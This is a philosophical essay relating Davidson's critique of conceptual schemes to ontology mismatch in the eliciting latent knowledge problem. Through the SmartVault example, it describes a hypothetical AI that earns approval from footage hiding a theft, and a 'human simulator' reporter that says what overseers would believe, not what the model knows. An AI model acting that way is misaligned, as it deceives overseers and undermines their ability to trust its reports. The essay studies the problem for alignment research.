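# Ontology mismatch in eliciting latent knowledge and the argument against alternative conceptual schemes

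## Reporting what a model knows, and what a conceptual scheme is

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety. One of the main difficulties they found is ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of variables or categories in which an agent models the world. A mismatch occurs when there is no obvious correspondence between the variables in a model's ontology and those in the human one. If a model does not use anything like our categories of diamonds and robbers, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about them.

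Philosophers debated a similar problem decades earlier. Some held that different peoples, or scientists of different periods, describe the world through conceptual schemes that can't be translated into one another. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, replied that nobody can make good sense of this idea. If Davidson was right and his reply also applies to machines, both of which are open to dispute, then at least part of the worry about ontology mismatch may rest on a confusion.

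### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI in charge of a vault with a diamond in it. The vault, called the SmartVault, has a camera and many actuators, which combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The owners cannot say which settings will stop a burglar, but they can watch a video and say whether it looks good, so the system relies on these judgments. A learned model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault takes those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search runs through action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video scores well. The vault then carries out that sequence.

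However, this setup rewards the appearance of a safe diamond. In some sequences that end in a good video, a convincing fake sits on the pedestal, or a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and leaves with the real diamond. The person rating the video sees a diamond and approves. But the predictor got the video right, and it could hardly have done so unless its computation included information about the robber and the screen, which is the latent knowledge.

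Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding cameras or other sensors, but a capable enough system might fool those too. They also dislike the idea of owners having to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather ask the predictor plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Restricting the questions in this way is known as narrow elicitation.

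To get answers, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. The reporter needs training, but people can't reliably label the hard cases, because those are the ones that fool them. The natural plan is to train on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so that anyone watching can tell what happened, even when the AI makes clumsy attempts at tampering. The correct answers become the training data, and the hope is that the reporter stays honest when the plans get more sophisticated. There is some reason for this hope, since the predictor has already worked out the situation, and reading off the result may be the most natural way to answer.

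To show how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can compute the probability of each value of the others. Christiano and colleagues admit that real models are much messier, but they think a training method that fails even in this clean case should not be relied on.

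Suppose the human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault," "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country." The predictor's net has no such node. It has a node for every position (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each node is whatever occupies that position. Translating from the predictor's net to the human's is easy in this example. A reporter can search the positions for the diamond, then set the human node to whichever option that position falls under. If the diamond's coordinates lie inside a backpack on its way down the road, the human node takes the value "inside a robber's pack," whatever the camera shows. A reporter that maps the predictor's own variables onto human concepts and answers from them is a direct translator.

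A human simulator instead takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video from the predictor, without using the position nodes. It then runs the human's reasoning on that material and reports the conclusion. If the robber's screen is good enough, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is in the vault, because a person who saw the footage would believe that.

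Both reporters get a perfect score on the training data, because the trainers picked situations that people understand, where the true answer and the human's answer are the same. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the true answer.

### The maps c and c*

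Christiano also put the contrast into symbols, which help to show exactly where the reporters diverge. The human's world-model is (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world as the human pictures them, for instance as rigid objects moving around over time. P is a probability distribution over those histories, covering how things are likely to start out and how they develop. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O is the function that maps each history to the observation it would produce. The AI's world-model has the same form, (S′, P′, Ω, O′), but its histories may contain small parts that join and separate where the human's contain whole objects, or a different taxonomy of plants and animals. The two models share only Ω, because the human and the AI watch the same camera.

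The intended map, c, goes from S′ to S. It takes a history as the AI models it and returns that history in human terms, for example by grouping parts into objects. Suppose also that there is a function, Answer, which fixes what a question in ordinary language comes to in the human model. An honest reply to question q, given observation ω, then requires the AI to infer which of its own histories are likely, carry the result across with c, and apply Answer:

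IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The human simulator has no need of c. It infers human histories straight from the observation:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

One can still think of this as a way of getting from the AI's model to the human's, only a roundabout one. Start with an AI history s′, generate the video it would produce, and ask which human histories could have produced that video:

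c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This is the indirect map, c*. It returns a probability distribution over S rather than a single history. More importantly, it can pass on only information that the camera captures.

The AI's model can contain two histories that produce the same video. In REAL′ the diamond is in the vault and the camera shows it. In FAKE′ the diamond is gone and a hacked camera shows the identical video. The human model includes both, as REAL and FAKE, since people know that camera footage can be faked. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect map sends both to REAL, or very nearly. This follows from Bayes' rule. When two histories predict the same video, watching it doesn't change the odds between them, so a person who gave this sort of hack one chance in a thousand beforehand will give it the same chance afterwards.

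This does not happen in the training data. The trainers used only cases in which the video makes clear what happened, so the observation O′(s′) leaves only one serious candidate in S as far as the question is concerned, and that candidate is c(s′). So c and c* give the same answers in these cases, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. They give different answers only when the observations are misleading, and those are the cases for which we wanted a reporter.

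It would help if training had a built-in preference for c, but a preference for simplicity may not be enough. HumanAnswer requires only the two world-models, while IntendedAnswer also requires the map c, which could be quite complicated. Christiano therefore found it plausible that HumanAnswer, the bad reporter, is simpler, though he called the argument shaky.

c also discards information, which will matter for the comparison with Davidson. Suppose the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's does not. Then c drops the bacteria, and their effects show up as noise in the human's model, where Alice is "sick" and sickness behaves unpredictably. So c can get every question in the human's repertoire right without translating everything the AI represents, since some of the AI's concepts may have no human counterpart.

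### Where mismatches come from, and what kinds there are

In the (x, y, z) example, the correspondence is obvious once someone points it out. Christiano and colleagues arrived at harder cases by trying to repair the training data. In their first attempt, one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and writes the labels. This catches a reporter that simulates the second person, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of.

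They then suppose that AI assistants help people learn new science, so that the labels are based on a better understanding of the world. But the predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors, and there is no particular reason to expect science to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Training a model to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold as they do.

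The remaining, more drastic option is for people to skip the science and adopt whichever Bayes net makes the best predictions. In the worst case, that net has no node for "diamond" or "robber". Somebody who adopted it would predict the video very well but have no idea how to label it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of working out the correspondence in such a case "ontology identification". They could not say whether it accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

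"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several forms that a mismatch could take. An AI might model the world at a lower level than people do, using atoms and the void instead of solid bodies and fluids, or vibrating strings instead of the standard model of particle physics. This is a useful mental picture, but the report considers it not very likely. An AI might also work at a higher level, with abstractions that people lack. For example, it might make long-term forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to the beliefs and preferences of individuals. The AI could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, and it should be good at forecasting what people will say, so the human simulator remains a risk.

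They fear a "messy" mismatch "by far" the most. In such a mismatch, the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and a person might not recognize them as abstractions at all. They give no worked example but point to large language models, whose internal behavior contains some structures that people can recognize and much that they cannot. In 2021 they thought it possible that such models mostly use human concepts nobody had yet located, but also that some of the models' thinking was quite alien and had no short explanation. A model with such alien thinking would still write good English, and it would become harder and harder to tell whether its English expressed its own beliefs or a prediction of what a human would say.

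Somewhat awkwardly, the mismatch that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats as most worrying is also the one it describes least. Atoms and memes are easy to describe because we already have words for them, so in those two cases translation has at least begun. The messy case has no such description, and perhaps could not have one and remain messy. Davidson's argument bears on this point.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, but its researchers now try to estimate neural networks' behavior more efficiently than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons as "mostly on the back burner." Researchers still use the terms "translator" and "simulator", as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations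 of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to turn a network's internal activations into readable text, which is about the nearest thing in practice to a reporter.

### Conceptual schemes

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts for describing the world. Conceptual relativism is the view that there are different schemes that resist translation into one another, and that truth or reality is relative to them. Davidson collects versions of the idea from several writers, and three are enough to illustrate it.

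The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that a language classifies and arranges "the stream of sensory experience." On this view, observers who face the same physical evidence may form different pictures of the universe unless their linguistic backgrounds are similar or can somehow be calibrated. Whorf thought that Hopi and English could not be calibrated because Hopi contains a metaphysics too foreign to ours.

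The historian of science Thomas Kuhn similarly claimed that scientists who work in different traditions "live in different worlds." He argued that they may keep using the words "force," "mass" and "element" after a scientific revolution, but some of those words now attach to nature differently, and no neutral vocabulary exists for comparing the old theory with the new one. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, which Davidson takes to mean that neither can be translated into the other.

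The third writer is the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose method of interpretation Davidson largely adopts. Quine described the conceptual scheme of science as a tool "for predicting future experience in the light of past experience." If "experience" is replaced with "camera footage," this comes close to describing what the SmartVault's predictor does, though the comparison is a reconstruction and Quine was writing about people. Quine also wondered whether the habit of dividing reality into separate objects is universal, and allowed that some remote language might follow a pattern we have not yet imagined. But he observed that anyone who translates such a language will adapt its pattern to their own.

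In each of these versions, a language or theory organizes experience or nature. What gets organized is common to everyone, but translation between the languages or theories fails. Christiano's notation fits this picture up to a point, with S and S′ as the two schemes and Ω as the shared experience. But Christiano assumes that the map c exists and asks whether training will find it, whereas a relativist about schemes would deny that the map exists. Most of what Davidson says concerns the relativist's claim.

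To discuss that claim, we need a way to tell when two schemes differ. Davidson identifies a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so speakers of French and English can share a scheme if their languages meet that condition. Two people would have different schemes only if translation between their languages failed. If schemes were separate from languages, we would have to picture a mind with one set of categories using a language with another, and then ask which set governs the person's thinking. Davidson also holds that people cannot lose their language and still think, so they cannot set their own scheme aside to compare it with others from outside.

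The SmartVault predictor forecasts video and speaks no language, so Davidson's definition does not settle whether its nodes amount to a conceptual scheme.

### Radical interpretation and charity

If the case for conceptual schemes depends on translation, it matters how translation begins. Davidson gives an example in which you see a ketch sail past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with a small second mast toward the stern, but the mast is ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Your companion may have made a mistake about the boat. But if they have good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that they see the mast correctly and use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You then reinterpret the word so that the belief you attribute to them is sensible. Davidson remarks that we do this all the time.

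When you interpret a companion's words, you can rely on a shared language and mostly shared beliefs. A radical interpreter has the same task but no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. Davidson grants the interpreter one kind of evidence, which is knowing which sentences the speaker accepts as true. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Almost any meaning would fit if the speaker's beliefs were strange enough. A speaker who calls a ketch a "yawl" could mean ketch and be right, mean yawl and be wrong, or mean lighthouse and be badly confused.

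Davidson's solution is to hold one of the unknowns roughly fixed. The interpreter must assume that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. This rule is called the principle of charity. The interpreter matches each sentence with circumstances that, as far as the interpreter can tell, hold when the speaker accepts it. The interpreter then adjusts these matches to keep the theory of the speaker's language reasonably simple and to allow for errors that have an explanation, such as a misjudgment in fog.

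The name is a little misleading, since interpreters make this assumption out of necessity rather than generosity. They cannot begin without it, which is why Davidson writes that if we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters." Charity still leaves room for disagreement. You and your companion can have a real argument about whether the boat is handsome, but only because you agree on so much else, including that there is a boat. Davidson concludes from this account of interpretation that no interpreter could ever have grounds for deciding that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from the interpreter's own.

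### Three possible verdicts

Nobody seems to have published a full version of Davidson's argument directed at ELK, so applying it involves some reconstruction. It fits naturally into the way Christiano and colleagues run their research, as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would fail. The situation may be improbable, but it must be coherent, and the builder can win a round by finding an inconsistency in it. A finding that today's models mostly use human concepts would not end the game, since the breaker could always imagine a later model that does not. Davidson's argument, if it works, would help the builder by showing that untranslatable concepts are incoherent, which would rule out the breaker's most troubling scenario.

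The argument against alternative conceptual schemes might dissolve the worry about ontology mismatch. If nothing could count as a set of concepts that cannot be translated into ours at all, then a predictor that knows about the theft must know it in terms that we could, at least in principle, put into words. The idea of a wholly alien ontology would then only seem to make sense.

Davidson's argument might instead shift the worry from whether a translation exists to whether training will find it, since training may settle on something else that sounds just as good. On this reading, Davidson gives us a reason to believe in c but no help in getting a reporter that uses c and not c*. This is close to the position of Christiano and colleagues, who think that some correct reporter should exist even in the worst case but lack a way to train it.

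Or the argument might beg the question. Davidson links having concepts to being open to interpretation by us. Someone worried about a messy mismatch fears that a system could model the world accurately, and use that model to control a vault, whether or not anybody can interpret it. Replying that such a system would not really have concepts seems only to settle how we use the word "concept," and it doesn't help us find out whether the diamond is still in the vault. Davidson was aware of this danger. He believed that whatever we cannot interpret as language is not speech, but he also wrote that making this a criterion would be mere fiat, and that it should be the conclusion of an argument.

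## The argument that alternative schemes make no sense, applied to AI

Relativists often compare conceptual schemes to points of view. Davidson argues that we can compare two points of view only if we can place both on a common map, and if there is a common map, the schemes are not as far apart as the relativist claims. The standard examples have the same problem. Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn described very well how things looked before a scientific revolution, using the vocabulary adopted after it.

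A relativist could reply that these are the mild cases and that the extreme ones would defeat description. Davidson therefore tries to work out what separates a scheme that is merely strange from one that makes no sense. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A conceptual scheme is a set of intertranslatable languages, so two schemes differ only if translation between their languages fails.
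2. The failure may be total, so that no significant range of sentences in one language has a translation in the other, or it may be partial.
3. To make sense of total failure, we need a way to recognize something as a language even though we cannot translate it.
4. The usual proposal is that a language stands in some relation to reality or to experience. Either it organizes them or it fits them.
5. Organizing does not help. We can tell that a language organizes things differently from ours only if we can already identify many of the same things in it.
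6. Fitting does not help either. To fit all possible evidence is just to be true, so an alternative scheme would have to be largely true and also untranslatable.
7. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, so we cannot make sense of that combination.
8. When translation fails only in part, nothing settles whether the speakers differ from us in their concepts or in their beliefs.
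9. We therefore cannot say that conceptual schemes differ, and for the same reason we cannot say that everyone shares one.

### Total failure of translation

Davidson begins his case against total failure of translation with the connection between language and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intend to present themselves as believing it. It is hard to see how we could attribute such a specific belief to a speaker whose words we cannot translate. Davidson admits that the relation between translating and attributing beliefs remains rather obscure, and that the case against untranslatable languages is therefore obscure too.

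An opponent might try to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Each language is close enough to the next, but the differences add up until the Plutonians' concepts are altogether alien to ours. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating Plutonian. If they tell us so, we have only our own translation of what they said, and such a surprising remark would be a reason to wonder whether we had translated it correctly.

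The example has a counterpart in AI. Suppose a weaker model, whose statements people can check, reports that it can read the internal states of a stronger model and finds concepts there that have no English equivalent. We could doubt our interpretation of the weaker model just as Davidson doubts our interpretation of the Saturnian. But we might also have evidence that he leaves out. If the weaker model used what it read to predict the stronger model's behavior, and the predictions kept coming true, we would have reason to think it had found something, though we still couldn't say whether it was a concept.

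Davidson then looks for an independent test of what counts as a language, starting with the idea that languages organize reality. If you were told to organize a closet but leave the shoes and shirts in it alone, you wouldn't know what to do. Similarly, a language can organize the world only by sorting the things in it. A foreign language may well have simple predicates that match none of ours, but we notice this because the two languages pick out the same objects. This local failure of translation makes sense against a background of translation that mostly works.

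Saying that a conceptual scheme organizes experience does not help either. We have to use familiar principles to tell experiences apart, whether they are losing a button, feeling warm or hearing an oboe, so a language that sorted them would be a lot like ours. Davidson also doubts that something could count as a language if it organized only experiences, since knives and forks, railroads and mountains need organizing too.

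The idea of fitting shifts attention from words to whole sentences, because we use sentences to make predictions and check sentences against evidence. A theory may fit all the evidence available today and still be false, but relativists mean all possible sensory evidence, past, present and future. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all of that is simply true. Saying that experience or the facts make it true adds nothing. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and that statement mentions no experience or fact for the sentence to fit.

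An alternative scheme would therefore have to be, in Davidson's words, "largely true but not translatable." Whether we can make sense of this depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation, and here Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski's Convention T is a test for theories of truth. A satisfactory theory for a language L must imply, for every sentence s of L, a statement of this form:

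s is true if and only if p

If L is English, p is the sentence s itself. If L is another language, p is a translation of s into English. So a theory of truth for German, written in English, must imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody could write the right-hand side of such a statement for a language that could not be translated at all. Davidson takes Convention T to embody our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and he concludes that a test for alternative schemes has little hope of working if it separates truth from translation.

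Davidson concedes that Convention T does not define truth and only suggests what truth in different languages has in common. The claim that we have no independent understanding of truth at all is much stronger, and this gap gives much of the force to the charge that his argument assumes its conclusion.

### Partial failure

Partial failure of translation looks more promising for the relativist, because the part we can translate might let us describe the part we cannot. But the principle of charity lets an interpreter trade off beliefs against meanings. Suppose some islanders apply a certain word to herring, cod and whales. We could translate it as "fish" and say they are wrong about whales, or as "animal that lives in the sea and has fins" and say they are right. The first translation attributes a false belief to them, and the second attributes a concept we have no single word for. Davidson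 holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose between a difference in belief and a difference in concepts.

Vocabulary does not settle the matter either. Davidson imagines himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering people to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about physiological states instead. If someone complies, he still cannot tell whether the new phrases play the same role as the old ones. People can also keep a word and change what they mean by it. This should worry anyone who trains a reporter. The reporter will use the word "diamond" because the word appears in its training data, and that alone is no evidence that it means the same thing by the word as we do.

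Davidson also declines to say that all of humanity shares a single conceptual scheme. If we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, he writes, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one." He rejects the division between scheme and uninterpreted content but keeps objective truth. He also accepts that the truth of a sentence depends on which language it belongs to, which he regards as harmless. The claim that we can't make sense of an alien scheme does not imply that a capable model must have ours, so his conclusion is weaker in one respect than an optimist about AI would like.

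### The case for dissolving the mismatch

Richard Rorty published a related argument in *The World Well Lost* (1972), two years before Davidson's paper. Sbeiling writes in *The Elimination of Sensations and the Loss of Philosophy* that Rorty borrowed part of it from Davidson and the philosopher Barry Stroud. Rorty asks us to imagine humanlike creatures that make many different sounds at one another and seem to affect one another's behavior by doing so. Researchers repeatedly try and fail to correlate the sounds with the creatures' surroundings and actions. Someone suggests that the creatures divide up the world differently than we do. But Rorty sees no way to tell whether this is true or the sounds are just sounds. If we accepted the suggestion, we could say that anything that gives off varied signals has an untranslatable language, and Rorty thinks such a language is as fanciful as an invisible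 color.

The predictor can take the place of Rorty's creatures. Its internal values vary with the footage and influence one another and its forecasts. If every attempt to correlate these values with anything we can describe failed, a pessimist would say that the predictor knows about the theft in alien terms. Rorty would ask how such a predictor differs from a mass of numbers that yields good forecasts but isn't about anything.

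A stronger version of the argument, which is a reconstruction and not Davidson's or Rorty's own, starts from how the breaker has to describe the case. The breaker says that the predictor knows a robber took the diamond, but that nothing in its ontology corresponds to robbers or diamonds. The breaker has then used an English sentence to give the content of the predictor's state, and so has begun to translate it. The breaker could instead say only that the predictor knows something or other. But then we lose our reason to think that its knowledge concerns the diamond, and a reporter that does not mention a theft is not withholding an answer to our question. Either way, no piece of knowledge both answers our question and lies wholly beyond translation. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they introduce the problem, so they seem to have thought the word needed care.

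McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, reaches a similar result without relying on translation. To think about someone's concept of red, you need the concept of red. So if you can conceive of an alien's concept, you already have it, and it is not alien. If you can't, you can still point at the alien and say "that scheme", but you don't know what you are referring to.

McGinn allows that incommensurable schemes may exist and concludes only that we cannot form the thought of one. This does not protect the vault, because the breaker needs only a machine that uses an alien concept, whether or not we can grasp it. McGinn also says that alien anatomy is different, since we can study a strange body without having one like it. Researchers can study a trained network in the same way. They can record its internal values, see which inputs raise or lower them, and change them to see what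 happens to the forecast. So when they point at part of a network, they know somewhat more about it than McGinn's dilemma allows.

Rorty's argument has a similar weakness when applied to machines. Yates's *Are there Alternative Conceptual Frameworks?* quotes a passage in which Rorty denies that we need to posit anything between the stimulus on a sense organ and the judgment that a "properly programmed organism" then forms. Yates replies that this phrase biases the argument, because the programming gives an organism its access to the world. One example in the paper is a captive frog that will starve surrounded by dead insects, apparently because its visual system responds only to moving ones. Davidson could accept this example, since we can easily say in English what the frog fails to see. But Yates's objection does apply to the SmartVault, because there is a trained network between the footage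 and the forecast, and its contents are what we want to know about.

### Denson and Fazi on language models

The published work closest to the dissolving case is an exchange between two scholars of digital media about large language models. Neither discusses ELK. M. Beatrice Fazi argued in *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) that such a model builds its own representational reality. On Fazi's account, the model has no senses and its words do not refer to things outside it, but the relations among its internal representations form a more or less stable whole, "not the world as such but a world."

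Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that this world within the machine looks like one more conceptual scheme. Following Davidson, Denson argues that we have no neutral standpoint from which to judge that the model's world differs from ours, and that we could not detect a general failure of translation while still treating the model's output as language. Denson also argues that we recognize a chatbot's hallucination as a mistake only because we take most of its output to be about the same objects we talk about. Denson concludes that language models refer, by and large, to our world, though indirectly, through the people whose writing trained them.

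Denson notices that this risks circularity, because the point at issue is whether the output is language of a kind we share. Denson replies that nobody has made sense of a global failure of translation, so we have no alternative to assuming common ground, and assuming it does not beg the question. The strength of this reply depends on Davidson's argument against the possibility of such a failure.

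Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, answers that hallucinations are errors only for us. A language model continues a text with probable words, and an invented citation is a normal product of that process. We cannot assume a shared ontology between people and models, "only shared tokens," the units of text that a model processes. People attach references to the tokens, but the model need not attach the same ones. Fazi counts three worlds: the machines' world, ours, and a shared one that the two sides would have to construct, as we would with visitors from another planet. Fazi denies that this is relativism, because we can still compare incommensurable ways of representing things, though with some difficulty. Fazi also rejects Davidson's assumption that to interpret is to translate.

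Denson's position on error fits the SmartVault better than Fazi's. Fazi says that from the model's perspective, its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its own representations. Coherence isn't enough for the predictor, because its training compares its forecasts with real footage. If it forecasts a diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal, it has made an error by the standard used to train it, whoever is watching.

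But Denson's argument also covers less than a builder would need. It starts from output that people can understand, and a human simulator produces excellent output of that kind. Inside the machine, words are converted into vectors and back, but Denson counts this as neither translation nor a failure of translation, because we have no more reason to think a computer's internal processing uses language than to think a brain's electrochemical activity does. If that is right, a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state is doing something Davidson's argument doesn't address, so the argument gives us no reason to expect that any reporter will do it correctly.

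### Is the shared video uninterpreted content?

Christiano's notation in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* may look easier for a follower of Davidson to attack, because S and S′ can be read as two schemes and the shared observations Ω as the neutral content that both have to fit. If that reading were right, the formal version of the worry would depend on scheme-content dualism, and a follower of Davidson could reject it before anyone trained a reporter.

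This reading is wrong about Ω. Davidson says that the neutral content must lie outside all schemes, and that it cannot be the subject matter of the two languages, because then translation between them would be possible. Christiano's example of an observation is a video, and people can describe videos, for instance by saying that a diamond sits on the pedestal and a shadow crosses the floor. Even if the predictor receives only an array of numbers, people can describe that too, one pixel at a time. So Ω is a small piece of the ordinary world that both models make forecasts about. Christiano has not assumed any uninterpreted content, so Davidson's attack on the dualism does not apply to his setup.

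This in some ways supports the case for dissolving the problem. We can match the predictor's output with sentences such as "the camera will show an empty pedestal at noon," and check at noon whether they are true. However strange the predictor's internal variables are, we can start translating from the output, so the SmartVault cannot be a case of total translation failure. Any failure must be partial and concern what lies behind the video.

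However, this common ground doesn't extend to the things we want to ask about. REAL′ and FAKE′, the histories with a genuine diamond and with a hacked camera, produce the same video. Agreement about Ω is therefore compatible with either answer. Davidson's step from fitting the evidence to being true doesn't help, because he takes it only for the totality of possible evidence, and Ω contains what certain cameras record. A model of the world could fit every frame of that footage and be wrong about the diamond. (Davidson later looked for the common element in the causes of belief, as Ernie Lepore explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), which might favor the diamond over the video.)

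We could try to close the gap by enlarging Ω. If it included everything that anyone could observe, such as the results of walking into the vault and testing the stone, REAL′ and FAKE′ would no longer look alike. Christiano considers a step in this direction, having AI helpers devise more and more ingenious observations, but he is unsure that it would scale. Even a very smart helper might do little more than build smaller and smaller cameras, and he suspects that simple ways to fake the results would remain unless defenders had a basic advantage over attackers. Unlike Davidson, who can refer to all possible evidence without collecting it, the vault's owners are limited to the sensors they can build.

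The same post contains something closer to uninterpreted content. Christiano suggests in passing that S and S′ might both lie downstream of an unobserved "real" world, S*. A reporter could then go from the AI's model up to S* and down to the human's model without passing through the video, which would avoid the loss of information that makes c* unreliable. But anyone building such a reporter would have to describe the elements of S* in some vocabulary, and S* would then be a third world-model that itself needs translating. Nobody can specify a map to elements that nobody can describe. Davidson's objection to uninterpreted content seems to work well against S*, but this matters little because Christiano saw no way to turn the idea into an algorithm, and the intended map c goes directly from S′ to S.

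### What is left of the dissolving case

The argument does count against the most extreme version of the breaker's story, in which a predictor knows that a robber took the diamond but its ontology has nothing in common with ours. Anyone who tells that story has to give up one of these two claims. People who say that a model knows something it has not reported should therefore be able to say, in human terms, what it knows. Narrow elicitation already meets this requirement because it is limited to questions that people understand.

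A messy mismatch doesn't have to be so extreme. Davidson allows that one language may have predicates that match nothing in another, as long as enough translation succeeds around them. Nearly all of a predictor's variables could be like those predicates. Perhaps no variable or small group of variables represents the diamond, but the joint state of a million variables differs between REAL′ and FAKE′. That state would then have a correct translation into "the diamond is gone," but the translation might be far too long for anyone to write down or recognize. Davidson's argument doesn't limit the length of a translation. It also can't show that the predictor must contain a diamond variable, since he refuses to say that schemes are one.

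It is also unclear how much of ELK depends on alien concepts. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano imagines an AI whose plan involves tiny machines that have no place in the human's model. The map c drops them, so people appear to be in control while the machines steer the future. He first expected this to be a severe problem, but later came to think it is probably manageable, because events we cannot understand are only a problem if they have consequences we do understand. Suppose the machines bias apparently random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. An honest AI could tell us about the bias without explaining the machines.

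Christiano tentatively concluded that researchers need to deal with corrupted observations but not with alien concepts. A corrupted observation can be ordinary and easy to describe in English, such as a hacked camera showing a diamond that is actually missing. Even if Davidson had proved that no predictor could have an alien concept, c and c* would still disagree about the hacked camera.

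## The charge that the argument assumes what it should prove

Many philosophers deny that Davidson proved that a language must be translatable into ours. They usually object that he assumes this claim in arguing for it. Such a premise would be circular, because nobody would have a reason to accept it without already accepting the conclusion. Other objections show only that a premise is disputed, meaning it has some independent support but perhaps not enough. A builder in the ELK game could use a disputed premise at some risk, but couldn't use a circular one because the breaker would refuse it.

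### From "we could not recognize it" to "it could not exist"

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson makes reality depend on what we can conceive of. Nagel counts as an idealist anyone who holds that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, now or after learning more. Edward (2009) reconstructs his case in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. They lack the concepts for much of mathematics and cannot be taught them, but that mathematics is still true. There could also be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed theirs, and these beings might grasp truths for which we could never acquire the concepts.

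One of the nine-year-olds might hear adults discussing calculus and conclude that they are making meaningless noises, because nothing he could ever say would translate their words. We can see that he would be wrong, but it is harder to see why the same reasoning should be reliable when we are the ones who can't translate.

Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, calls the faulty step verificationism, the doctrine that a concept has content only if we have a test for applying it. Davidson looks for a way to tell that something is a language without translating it, finds none, and infers that nobody has made sense of an untranslatable language. But what makes something a language is one question, and how we find out that it is one is another. Even if the idea of a totally untranslatable language were hopelessly unclear to us, Sankey argues, it would not follow that no such language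 exists. Recognition may also be easier than Davidson allows. People identify coded messages as messages before anyone breaks the code, and travelers can recognize the local language without understanding it. (These examples help less with a machine, since we recognize codes partly because we know that people write them.)

Davidson's best answer is probably that a meaning can't be undetectable. *Radical Interpretation and Alternative Conceptual Schemes* argues that what a sentence means is publicly accessible, not something only the speaker could know, so a person who has all the relevant behavioral evidence and reasons well from it should be able to work it out. A diamond can exist where nobody will ever find it, but a meaning that no amount of evidence could reveal would be very odd. If this is right, we can infer that a meaning doesn't exist from the fact that an ideal interpreter could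 not find it.

That premise is disputed but not circular, since someone can believe that meaning is public without having any opinion about alternative schemes. But it covers less than a builder would like, because the SmartVault predictor's behavior consists of forecasts, and the histories REAL′ and FAKE′ lead to the same forecast. The premise that meaning is public therefore guarantees nothing about a difference that shows up only inside the machine.

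Edward also argues that Nagel's comparison explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but that Nagel never discusses Davidson's reason for departing from this view, which was his use of Tarski. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. Davidson can also accept Nagel's superior beings, because he denies only that there are truths our language cannot express. Superior beings might state truths that our language can express but we can't understand. A child who knows how to play chess could be in a similar position after seeing a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. The child has every concept the explanation uses, such as "king" and "move," but can't keep the whole explanation in mind.

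The defense works, but it gives the vault's owners less than they might hope for. A correct English translation of everything in the predictor's state could be as far beyond them as the four-move checkmate is beyond the child. Still, the child does understand that the opponent could have won in four moves, and narrow elicitation is meant to produce answers of this kind. The owners understand "The diamond is gone", even if they could never follow the predictor's grounds for it. But the child has to trust the players, and a human simulator's answers would be just as easy to understand.

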